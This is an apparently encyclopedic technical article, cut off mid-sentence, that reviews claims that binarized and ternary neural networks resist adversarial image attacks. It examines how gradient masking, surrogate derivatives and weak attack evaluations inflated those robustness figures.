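# Adversarial robustness claims for binarized and ternary neural networks

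## Binarized and ternary networks, and how robustness is measured

A binarized neural network (BNN) restricts its weights, and usually the signals its hidden layers pass on, to the values −1 and +1. A ternary network also allows zero. Ordinary networks, called full-precision in this literature, typically store each of these values in 32 bits. The coarser values save memory and computing time, which matters on phones and embedded chips. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) proposed that such networks might also better resist some adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an input that make a network misclassify it. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that resistance is real and how much comes from attacks that failed because they couldn't get useful gradients from the network.

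### The binarized layer

A layer of a BNN works in three steps. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight of −1 or +1. It passes the sum through batch normalization, which subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Last comes the sign function, which returns +1 for zero or anything above it and −1 for anything below. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write the whole layer as

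y = bin(BatchNorm(sign(W) · x))

where x is the layer's input, W its matrix of weights and bin the final rounding to one bit. They round to 0 and 1 where most authors use −1 and +1, but a linear change of variables turns one into the other. Once training is over the batch normalization constants stay fixed, so each neuron amounts to a signed count with a threshold: add the inputs with their plus and minus signs, and check on which side of a fixed number the total falls.

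The first and last layers are usually quantized less than the layers between them. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) feed 8-bit pixel values into the first layer. An image has three colour channels, while an inner layer may have 512, so rounding the input would save little. Galloway and colleagues go further and keep the first layer's weights and activations in floating point. The last layer omits the sign function because a classifier needs graded scores to rank its classes. An attacker can therefore still change the input in small steps, and the output still varies by degrees, although the signals in between are one-bit.

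Some BNNs are only weight-binarized, with binary weights and ordinary activations, while fully binarized networks have binary weights and activations. This difference matters for attacks. Trained weights are constants, so a weight-binarized network still has an ordinary gradient with respect to its input. A fully binarized network applies a sign function at every hidden layer, which obstructs that gradient.

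Rounding a weight of 0.02 up to 1 makes it fifty times larger, and sums of such weights can run far outside the usual range. Many designs add a scaling factor, a number that multiplies the layer's output and brings it back. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived the best value for it. They look for the binary filter B and the positive number α that minimize ‖W − αB‖². For a filter of n weights the square expands to α²n − 2αWᵀB + WᵀW. Only the middle term depends on B, and it does the most good when every entry of B has the sign of the matching weight. Setting the derivative in α to zero then gives

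α = (|W₁| + … + |Wₙ|) / n

which is the mean absolute weight. A filter with weights 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.3 times (+1, −1, +1). Galloway and colleagues let training find a small multiplier instead. Networks without any scaling factor can produce scores so large that the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, saturates, and this will matter a good deal for gradient attacks.

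Li, Zhang and Liu (2016), in *Ternary weight networks*, constrained the weights to +1, 0 and −1, so a weight close to zero can become 0, whereas a binary network would force it to +1 or −1. *Loss-aware Weight Quantization of Deep Networks* (2018) gives the rule for a threshold Δ and scaling factor α: weights above Δ become α, weights below −Δ become −α, and those in between become 0. One variant learns separate scaling factors for the positive and negative weights. *Soft Threshold Ternary Networks* (2022) covers networks that ternarize each layer's inputs as well as the weights.

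### What the rounding saves and costs

A one-bit weight takes 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit weight, and a ternary weight, stored in two bits, takes 1/16. Rastegari and colleagues report that AlexNet, an older image classifier, has 61 million parameters and takes up 249 megabytes. In binary form, the same parameters would fit in about 8 megabytes. Binary weights also remove the multiplications, leaving only additions and subtractions, and they put the resulting speed-up at roughly twofold.

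The larger gain comes when the activations are binary too. The product of two numbers that are each −1 or +1 is +1 exactly when they agree. A processor can therefore compare two strings of bits with a single logical operation (XNOR) and count the positions where they agree. If k of n positions agree, the products sum to 2k − n. Rastegari and colleagues claim 58-fold faster convolutions, though that figure is based on counting high-precision operations. Courbariaux and colleagues timed a network on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and found it 7 times faster than with an unoptimized baseline. Much of the work on attacks uses either MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes.

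Binarization reduces accuracy only slightly on small tasks such as MNIST, where one of the fully binarized networks of Courbariaux and colleagues had a test error of 0.96 percent, compared with 0.94 percent for a standard network. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, is harder. According to *RedBit* (2023), AlexNet classifies 56.6 percent of ImageNet images correctly in full precision, 56.8 percent with binary weights and scaling factors, and 44.2 percent with binary weights and activations.

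### Training with a made-up derivative

Networks learn by gradient descent, but the sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Courbariaux and colleagues work around this problem in two ways.

Courbariaux and colleagues keep a real-valued copy of every weight. Each training step rounds the copies to −1 or +1, runs the network with the rounded weights, and applies the resulting update to the copies. The updates are so small that if the weights were rounded after each one and no copies were kept, they would never change. With copies, small updates add up. For example, a stored weight of 0.025 that falls by 0.01 per step goes to 0.015, 0.005 and then −0.005, so the binary weight flips at the third step. Courbariaux and colleagues also clip the copies to the range from −1 to 1, because the copies would otherwise drift outwards with no effect on the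 signs. The copies can be discarded after training. *Ternarization of Vision Language Models for use on edge devices* (2025) trains ternary weights in the same way, from stored, clipped, real-valued ones.

To send a gradient backwards through the sign function, they substitute a surrogate derivative, known as the straight-through estimator. Suppose q = sign(r), and let g(q) be the gradient of the loss with respect to q. The surrogate sets

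g(r) = g(q) if |r| ≤ 1, and g(r) = 0 otherwise.

The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so training uses a surrogate that passes the gradient through unchanged where the input to the sign lies between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero elsewhere. This surrogate is the derivative of a ramp that rises from −1 to +1, not of the step that the network uses. Courbariaux and colleagues found that training got significantly worse without this cut-off. An attacker who wants the gradient of a fully binarized network with respect to its input faces the same zero derivative and usually uses the same surrogate, which is not guaranteed to point in the right direction.

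### Adversarial examples and the two standard gradient attacks

An adversarial example for an image x is a nearby image x′ that the network misclassifies. The perturbation budget ε limits how far x′ can be from x. In most studies of binarized networks, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, and the attacker may change all pixels at once. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 0.03 of the full range. On MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, researchers use budgets as high as 0.3.

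Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the predicted label. Many black-box attackers train a substitute network, find inputs that fool it, and use those inputs on the original network, which often works. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, so a network claimed to be robust has to withstand untargeted ones.

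The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start from a single weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. No input has moved by more than ε, yet the effect grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. For a whole network they replace the weights by the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input:

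x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. For a targeted attack one puts the target label in place of y and subtracts. With ε = 0.25 the method left a shallow classifier wrong on 99.9 percent of MNIST test images.

FGSM takes one step and trusts that the loss is roughly linear along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that its designers meant it to be fast, not optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each:

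xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here η is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The attacker often repeats the run from several random starting points inside the budget. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022), for example, uses a budget of 8 pixel steps, η = 2 and 20 iterations.

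Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. Their evidence comes from networks with usable gradients, and there is no reason to assume the conjecture holds for a network whose gradient is computed from a substitute function.

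### Attacks give upper bounds

True robustness is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change within the budget. An attack measures adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after one particular search for a change that causes an error. Because the search can miss such a change, adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, and the strongest of several attacks gives the tightest bound.

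One of Gupta and Ajanthan's results shows how loose the bound can be. A fully binarized network on CIFAR-10 had 78.01 percent accuracy under PGD with one random start, but 59.26 percent with twenty starts and no other changes. The first figure overstated the network's robustness by at least 18.75 points, and the second may overstate it too.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) draws practical rules from this: an evaluation should never rely on FGSM alone, it should include attacks adapted to the defence being tested, and it should score each input by its worst result across all attacks. For example, if one attack breaks 60 of 100 images and another breaks 30, including ten that the first missed, the network's accuracy is at most 30 percent, compared with 40 percent under the first attack alone.

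Given enough time, an exact verifier either proves that no change within the budget fools the network on a given input or returns one that does. If it finishes on every test input, its count of robust inputs is exact for that test set and budget. Incomplete methods, which Jia and Rinard call certification, can fail to decide, so they give only a lower bound on that count. Even exact results cover only the inputs tested. For full-precision networks, they are also subject to floating-point rounding errors, which BNNs largely avoid because logical formulas can describe BNNs exactly.

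### A single neuron

A neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ returns +1 for the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), because the sum is 0.2. We assume this output is correct. Tiny changes to the inputs leave the output at +1, so the true gradient is (0, 0, 0). FGSM adds a multiple of the gradient's sign, which is zero here, so it returns the original input. PGD started from the same point repeats this step twenty times with the same result. Both attacks therefore fail at a budget of 0.1, and the neuron appears perfectly robust on this input.

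Lowering x₁ and x₂ by 0.1 each and raising x₃ by 0.1 changes the input to (0.1, 0, 0.2), the sum to −0.1, and the output to −1. Any budget above 0.2/3, or about 0.067, is enough to change the output, so the true robustness at 0.1 is zero.

The surrogate derivative makes the attack work here. The sum 0.2 lies between −1 and 1, so the surrogate passes the gradient (1, 1, −1), and a step against it is exactly the change just made. Multiplying the sum by ten before taking the sign leaves the neuron's output the same for every input, so the neuron is just as easy to fool. But the sum is now 2, which is outside that range, so the surrogate gradient is zero again.

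### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness. It found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. The paper divides the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because some operation has no derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or its input, so a single sample is misleading. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large over a long computation.

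BNNs can show all three. The sign function shatters the gradient in the strict sense, and some of Galloway and colleagues' networks draw their weights at random on every run. Gupta and Ajanthan nonetheless classify the BNNs they tested under vanishing gradients. They argue that these networks have no randomness and can learn from scratch, so some usable signal must get through. That reasoning is fair for weight-binarized networks, but fully binarized ones are trained with a surrogate gradient, so their ability to learn is weaker evidence about the direction an attacker needs.

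Athalye and colleagues also list five symptoms:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack has got stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some inputs, when they could simply turn the image into something else.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
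- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The neuron above has the fourth symptom, since a random change of up to 0.1 per input flips its output about once in 48 tries, while a gradient attack from the original input never does. Carlini and colleagues regard the second symptom as strong evidence of masking when gradient-free attacks outperform white-box ones.

Gupta and Ajanthan ran checks of this kind on a binarized network. Extra iterations did not help PGD, and adversarial examples made on a full-precision counterpart reduced the BNN's accuracy more than PGD applied to it directly. Both results suggest gradient masking. Raising the perturbation budget, however, produced normal behavior, which they attribute to the random first step of their attack. Passing a single check is therefore weak evidence that masking is absent, and Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of checks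 might not catch every case.

A defence can pass all five checks for gradient obfuscation and still be less robust than it appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines one such defence, which adds learned random noise to a network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94 to 60.60 percent. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50 percent, below that of the network without noise.

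## The first reports that binarized networks resist gradient attacks

The case for binarized neural networks (BNNs) began with the argument behind FGSM, that tiny pixel changes add up in a nearly linear network. Galloway and colleagues reasoned that a network that rounds at every hidden layer is less linear, so the changes might add up less reliably. They also suspected that BNNs would be hard to attack for the same reason they are hard to train, since training and attacks both follow gradients.

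They tested this mostly on MNIST with three small convolutional networks. Model A is full-precision. Model B has binary weights and activations in its hidden layers. Model C adds a learned scaling factor, typically around 0.01, to Model B's design. They tested each model at three widths, with 64, 128 or 256 filters in the first layer and twice as many in every later layer. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the 256-filter networks without adversarial training.

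| | Full precision (A) | Plain binary (B) | Scaled binary (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 98.9 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 74 | 89 | 73 |
| FGSM, budget 0.3 | 17 | 78 | 16 |
| FGSM on a substitute network, budget 0.3 | 73 | 39 | 54 |

### One scaling factor removes the advantage

Under FGSM at a perturbation budget of 0.3, the plain binary network kept 78 percent accuracy, the full-precision network 17 percent, and the scaled binary network 16 percent. The hidden weights and activations are just as binary in the scaled network as in the plain one, so if one-bit rounding protected a network against FGSM, it should have protected both. Among the narrowest networks, at a budget of 0.1, the scaled binary network did worse than the full-precision one, with 56 percent accuracy against 74 percent.

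Galloway and colleagues trained the plain and scaled networks separately, so the two differ in their learned weights as well as in the scaling factor. Rescaling the scores of a single trained network would be a better controlled test. Still, the scaled network classifies unchanged images more accurately than the plain one, so it is hard to argue that it simply learned the task badly.

The plain binary network's apparent robustness also grew with width. Its accuracy at budget 0.3 rose from 59 percent with 64 filters to 70 percent with 128 and 78 percent with 256, while the scaled network's accuracy stayed between 11 and 16 percent. Wider layers add up more terms of size one, so without a scaling factor their sums can grow larger.

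### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM takes a single step, so Galloway and colleagues also ran a much stronger iterative attack, the one that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced. In its targeted form the attacker picks a wrong class t and looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(0, maxⱼ≠ₜ Zⱼ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ))

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes and Zⱼ is the network's score for class j before the softmax. The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. The constant c sets how much the attacker cares about fooling the network compared with keeping the change small, and the attacker usually tries several values. An optimizer then follows the gradient of the whole expression for a hundred steps or more.

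Unlike FGSM, this attack works on the scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax doesn't eliminate its gradient. It also has no perturbation budget, so the change to the input can be large even though the attack is designed to keep it small.

Galloway and colleagues made 90,000 targeted attempts on each network, one for each of the nine wrong digits for every test image. The undefended full-precision networks fell to zero accuracy within 100 iterations, while the plain binary network kept 7 percent with 64 filters, 12 percent with 128 and 22 percent with 256. Binary and full-precision networks behaved similarly for the first few iterations and diverged only after 10 to 20. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the plain binary network still had about 19 percent accuracy. Galloway and colleagues stress that this run took about a hundred times as long as training the network.

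The cost is real, but the 19 percent is weak evidence of robustness. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should eventually succeed on every image, and Athalye and colleagues count failure to do so as a symptom of gradient masking. The size of the successful changes would be a better measure. It averaged 3.2 for the 256-filter binary network, but without a matching figure for the full-precision network it is hard to say whether that is large.

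The binary network also did about nine points better than the full-precision one against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes a small number of pixels, two at a time. Galloway and colleagues attribute the gap to the attack, because the effect of changing a pair of pixels is noisy in a binarized network.

### Attacking through a substitute

If a network's gradient is the obstacle, an attacker can use the gradient of another network instead. Galloway and colleagues took 150 images withheld from the test set, labeled them with the network under attack, and trained a small ordinary network on those labels. For six rounds, they perturbed the images in the directions to which this substitute was most sensitive, labeled the new images with the original network, and trained the substitute further. They then ran FGSM on the substitute with a budget of 0.3 and fed the resulting images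 to the original network.

The ranking reversed when the attacker used another network's gradient. With 256 filters, the full-precision network kept 73 percent, the scaled binary network 54 and the plain binary network 39. The plain binary network had looked strongest when the attacker used its own gradient. The gap between the two binary networks is less dependable than their gap to full precision, since at 128 filters they were nearly level, at 55 and 56 percent, while the full-precision network had 78.

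Comparing the two FGSM attacks on the same network is more informative than comparing networks. The white-box attack should do more damage, and it does on both the full-precision network (17 percent accuracy with the real gradient, 73 percent with the substitute's) and the scaled binary network. But it does less damage to the plain binary network, where accuracy is 78 percent with the real gradient and 39 percent with the substitute's. Both attacks use the same budget and formula, so the 78 percent figure overstated the network's robustness by at least 39 points.

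These experiments don't prove that the plain binary network is the least robust of the three, and they can't settle the ranking. When each network is scored by the lower of its two FGSM accuracies, the plain binary network still appears to lead, with 39 percent against 17 for full precision and 16 for scaled binary. But its 39 percent comes from a transferred attack, which gives only a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack. On the full-precision network, the transferred attack left accuracy 56 points higher than ordinary FGSM did, and it may have been just as weak on the binary one.

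The CIFAR-10 transfer results cover only full-precision and scaled binary networks, and they are close together. At 256 filters, the undefended full-precision network's accuracy fell from 63 to 22 percent and the scaled binary network's from 61 to 21. Galloway and colleagues conclude that binary networks were slightly more robust on CIFAR-10, but their numbers support this only after training on FGSM examples, when the binary network had 28 percent accuracy and the full-precision network had 19. The test is also crude. Its perturbation budget of 0.3 is about 77 pixel steps out of 255, nearly ten times the budget used in most later CIFAR-10 studies, and it left both undefended networks not far above the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

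### What Galloway and colleagues claimed

Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected two kinds of gradient masking. They found the first by measuring the output scores, which were about four times larger in the plain binary network with 64 filters than in the scaled or full-precision versions. They compared this to defensive distillation, an earlier defence that trains a network with its scores divided by a large constant (the temperature) and then deploys it without the division. The scores are then so large that the softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes. Attackers had already broken that defence by guessing the constant or using a black-box attack.

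The other kind comes from the rounding itself. They trained tiny networks on the logical AND of two inputs and plotted how the output changes with one of them. With one binarized hidden layer, the networks still learned a reasonable boundary between the two answers, but the derivative was full of sharp edges and peaks. With twice as many hidden units, the derivative was almost unusable. A scaling factor doesn't fix this, and they believe this irregularity is why even scaled binary networks resist targeted attacks better. They add that binarization may also improve the decision boundary by acting as a regularizer, which would be real robustness. The AND example is weak evidence for that, since an image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs rather than two.

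In the abstract of their paper, which appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, Galloway and colleagues are more careful than the paper's reputation suggests. They claim that very low-precision networks offer "improved robustness against some adversarial attacks" and at worst match full-precision networks. They also warn that BNNs without a scaling factor resemble defensive distillation and its "false notion of security". So they did not present the 78 percent as a sign of real robustness, and they conclude that binarization brought no substantial improvement against single-step attacks. The best white-box figure they report in the conclusion, 71 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack, comes from a network that draws some of its weights at random.

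"On par in the worst case" is still generous. It fits the networks trained with PGD, which came within a point of each other in the substitute attack at 256 filters, but not the undefended ones, where the scaled binary network trailed by 19 points.

Later readers often remember only part of this history. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark of binarized networks, describes the original claim as robustness through randomness and calls that robustness fake. That description omits the deterministic networks, which had a different problem.

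### A broader claim from FGSM alone

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, went further and called BNNs intrinsically more robust than full-precision networks. They argued that coarser parameters leave less untrained space around the data into which an attacker could push an image. They tested this claim only with white-box FGSM.

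Panda and colleagues' results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the binary version of AlexNet did better than the full-precision version up to a budget of 2 pixel steps. At 8 steps its accuracy was 55.1 percent against 61.1 for the full-precision version, and at 32 steps it was 38.6 against 47.1. On MNIST, with four layers of 6,144 neurons each, the binary network did clearly better (89.4 percent against 75.9 at a budget of 0.1). With 600 neurons per layer, the full-precision network was ahead from a budget of 0.2 upwards. Panda and colleagues conclude that binary networks withstand large perturbations only if they have enough capacity. The same pattern would appear if wider unscaled networks masked their gradients more, as they did in Galloway and colleagues' experiments, and FGSM alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

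They justify leaving out black-box attacks by saying that white-box robustness guarantees black-box robustness at similar budgets. This holds for true robustness but not for accuracy under one white-box attack, as the drop from 78 to 39 percent in Galloway and colleagues' plain binary network had already shown.

### Binary weights against binary activations

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, ran a more informative set of attacks. Using CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), they compared a full-precision network with versions at 1 to 4 bits. At each precision they trained one network with only its weights rounded and another with its activations rounded too. They criticize Galloway and colleagues for relying on MNIST and random weights. The criticism is only partly fair, because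 that earlier work also included deterministic networks and CIFAR-10 transfer attacks.

Besides FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, and two attacks that need only the network's outputs. SPSA estimates a direction by randomly nudging many pixels at once and comparing the results. ZOO nudges one pixel at a time up and down and divides the change in output by the size of the nudge. FGSM, BIM and SPSA all had a budget of 0.03. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

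| | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 89 | 88 | 79 |
| FGSM | 12 | 11 | 66 |
| BIM, 100 steps | 7 | 7 | 66 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Binary weights alone gave no protection against any of the five attacks. The apparent resistance appeared only with binary activations, which put a sign function in the path of the gradient. With 2 to 4 bits for both weights and activations, the gradient attacks worked almost as well as on the full-precision network, except for FGSM on SVHN, where accuracy was about ten points higher.

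For the fully binarized network, a hundred steps of BIM were no more effective than one step of FGSM. This looks like gradient masking, though the attack settings also contributed. Bernhard and colleagues used steps of 0.0003, so a hundred steps reach the perturbation budget of 0.03 only if they all go in the same direction. When the gradient keeps changing direction, the steps partly cancel and the image ends up well inside the budget.

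SPSA is the fairest test because it stays within the same budget as BIM and never uses the surrogate derivative. It reduced the fully binarized network's accuracy to 16 percent, so the 66 percent measured under BIM was at least 50 points too high. On SVHN, accuracy was 79 percent under BIM and 40 percent under SPSA. The Carlini-Wagner results are lower, at 11 and 6 percent, but that attack has no budget. In its successful examples on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.08 for the binarized network, compared with 0.04 for the full-precision network.

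The binarized network did somewhat better, keeping 16 percent accuracy under attack where the full-precision network kept none, and the attacker needed larger changes to fool it. Bernhard and colleagues read this as a sign that the loss of a binarized network is difficult to optimize over, and conclude that quantization offers very poor protection. Some of the remaining advantage could be real, but both measurements are only upper bounds on robustness, because a better search might have fooled the network more often or with smaller changes.

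ZOO shows that an attack can fall short against a binarized network even if it doesn't use the network's gradients. It defeated the full-precision network completely but left the fully binarized one with 56 percent accuracy. ZOO estimates slopes by changing one pixel by a tiny amount. Usually this flips no hidden activation, so the output stays the same and the estimated slope is zero. Occasionally an activation flips, the output jumps, and dividing the jump by the tiny change in the pixel gives an enormous slope. SPSA handles this noise better.

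Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made on one network fool another. FGSM examples made on the full-precision network reduced the fully binarized network's accuracy to 58 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63 percent on SVHN. FGSM applied directly to the binarized network reduced it less, to 66 and 78 percent. Galloway and colleagues found the same pattern in a stronger form on easier images. BIM examples made on the binarized CIFAR-10 network lowered the full-precision network's accuracy only from 89 to 88 percent. Gradients from networks of different precision were nearly orthogonal, especially when one of the networks was fully binarized.

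### Deeper networks and ImageNet

The most favourable of these reports, *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021), came from engineers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich. It compared binarized networks with pruned networks, which had half their parameters removed, and with distilled networks, which learn from another network's softened outputs. On CIFAR-10, the engineers used ResNet20 and ResNet56, image classifiers with 20 and 56 layers, and binarized them with XNOR-Net and with ABC-Net, which approximates each layer by a weighted sum of several binary ones. Binarizing ResNet56 lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 93.9 percent in full precision to 83.2 percent with XNOR-Net, but only to 92.8 percent with the largest ABC-Net.

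Vemparala and colleagues ran PGD and counted the steps until accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of random guessing. The full-precision ResNet20 reached that level within 5 steps. Its XNOR-Net version took 20 steps, and two of the three ABC-Net versions took about 60. The full-precision ResNet56 lasted no more than 10 steps, while its XNOR-Net version never fell that far. Vemparala and colleagues interpret the slower collapse as a sign of resilience, but a network that falls to chance after 60 steps has adversarial examples within the budget for nearly every image, as does one that falls after 5, and the extra steps take very little computation. The XNOR-Net version of ResNet56 is the only real exception, and it dropped to second-worst under FGSM when the budget was large.

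The distilled networks also held out longer against PGD, for 15 steps in ResNet20 and 40 in ResNet56. Vemparala and colleagues attribute the distilled networks' resistance to FGSM to saturated gradients. The Carlini-Wagner attack broke every network in the study with minimal effort, including the distilled and binarized ones, as would be expected if the binarized networks also owed much of their resistance to bad gradients.

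Their better evidence comes from attacks that don't use gradients. LocalSearch perturbs a few pixels, keeps the changes that work and searches the pixels around them, while GenAttack evolves a population of perturbed images over many generations. The binarized CIFAR-10 networks resisted both attacks better than the other networks did. Gradient masking in the narrow sense can't explain this, but ZOO's failure in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments shows that a gradient-free search can also get stuck on a binarized network.

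The ImageNet results are less favourable to binarized networks. Under FGSM at the smallest strength tested, the full-precision ResNet18 kept 12.8 percent accuracy and the XNOR-Net version kept 7.6 percent. Under five steps of PGD at strength 0.1, the binarized networks were more accurate, with 8.8 percent for XNOR-Net and 15.1 percent for an ABC-Net, compared with 3.1 percent for full precision. At strength 0.5, all three were below 1 percent.

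At the lower of two attack strengths, GenAttack cut XNOR-Net's accuracy from 49.1 to 13.1 percent in 200 generations, and the full-precision network's from 69.0 to 16.4 percent. But it rarely steered XNOR-Net to the attacker's chosen class, succeeding on only 0.6 percent of images, compared with 14.5 percent for the full-precision network.

Vemparala and colleagues offer two explanations for the resilience they report. The first is that BNNs need a straight-through estimator, which makes white-box attacks challenging. This is close to a definition of gradient masking, and it gives no reason to think adversarial examples are any rarer. The second is based on heat maps of the image regions that drive a prediction. In their example, a picture of a car, these regions were smaller for binarized networks, so an attacker might be less likely to hit the critical pixels. That could slow down LocalSearch,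 which tries a few pixels at a time, but FGSM and PGD don't have to find the critical pixels because they change every pixel at once.

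## What one-bit rounding does to a perturbation and to its gradient

In the forward pass, rounding can erase or enlarge the attacker's perturbation, which affects how robust the network actually is. In the backward pass, it can mask the gradient, which makes the network look more robust without changing its actual robustness. Both can happen in the same BNN, so its accuracy under FGSM or PGD reflects a mix of the two effects.

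### Changes that cross no threshold

The clearest case of real robustness through rounding comes from a different kind of classifier, the weightless neural network. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) study networks that turn each input into bits by comparing it with fixed thresholds, then look those bits up in tables. A perturbation that crosses no threshold changes no bits, so the prediction stays the same whatever the attack.

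For a perturbation budget ε, they count the thresholds that lie within ε of each input value. If the total is zero, no bit can change and the input is provably safe. Their example has two input values, 0.34 and 0.74, thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a budget of 0.07. The first value can cross only the threshold at 0.4 and the second only the one at 0.8, so at most two bits can change.

They also derive a guarantee for inputs where some bits can change. The network reads its bits in groups, and each group gives each class either one vote or none. If q groups contain a bit that can change, the leading class can lose at most q votes and a rival can gain at most q, so a lead of more than 2q votes is safe. Coarse rounding helps here, since adding thresholds on MNIST could make a network much easier to attack while its accuracy on unchanged images stayed almost the same.

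A BNN usually leaves the pixels unrounded, and its first sign function comes after a weighted sum. If that sum lies a distance m from the neuron's threshold, the neuron is certain to keep its output only when

m > ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights of −1 and +1, the right-hand side is εn. At a budget of 0.1, an attack can therefore shift a neuron's sum over 784 mid-grey pixels by 78.4. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the sum typically shifts by about 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. The first rounding therefore absorbs random noise far better than it absorbs an attack. An attacker can't shift every neuron by the maximum at once, because the neurons have different weights, but flipping a few of their outputs may be enough for the attack to succeed.

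If no neuron in the first rounded layer flips, all later layers receive the same bits and the prediction can't change. If one flips, its output changes by 2, even if its sum moved only from 0.01 to −0.01, and each sum it feeds in the next layer also changes by 2. Galloway and colleagues apply batch normalization just before the rounding so that the sums centre on zero, which puts the threshold where the sums are densest. If the normalized sums follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 8 percent of them lie within 0.1 of zero. In a layer of 512 neurons, about 41 would be close enough to zero for a small change in their sums to flip them.

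### Error amplification

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding activations inside a network made it less accurate under attack, although earlier work had defended networks by reducing the colour depth of the input image. They attacked a Wide ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8 pixel steps. With 5-bit activations, the network classified unchanged images about as well as at full precision (94.7 percent against 94.8), but its accuracy under attack fell from 39.3 percent to 30.2. With one-bit activations, accuracy under attack was 9.0 percent, though that network classified only 42.0 percent of unchanged images correctly, so much of the loss is ordinary inaccuracy.

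To see why, they ran 128 images and their attacked versions through the first layer, with and without 3-bit rounding, and measured how far apart the two sets of activations were relative to their size. Rounding brought the activations closer together when the attack budget was small and pushed them further apart when the budget was above about 3 pixel steps.

Rounding doesn't automatically reduce the effect of a small attack. Suppose the rounding levels are 1 apart, the attack shifts each value by 0.1, and the values are spread evenly. One value in ten then crosses a threshold and jumps by 1, while the other nine don't change. The average change is still 0.1, but the average squared change rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Rounding has therefore made the change about three times larger in Euclidean distance, the measure Lin and colleagues use. Rounding removes small changes only if most values are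 far from the thresholds, for example because many activations are close to zero. A larger attack can then push many of them across a threshold at once.

Depth makes this worse. Lin and colleagues found that the relative distance between clean and attacked activations grew from layer to layer, and grew more with fewer bits. A change that is small enough for rounding to erase at the first layer may be too large several layers later. They describe this growth with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. For layers φ₁ to φ_L,

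Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

Ten layers that each magnify a change by up to 1.5 can together magnify it by up to 58. Their remedy, which they call defensive quantization, adds a penalty to the training loss:

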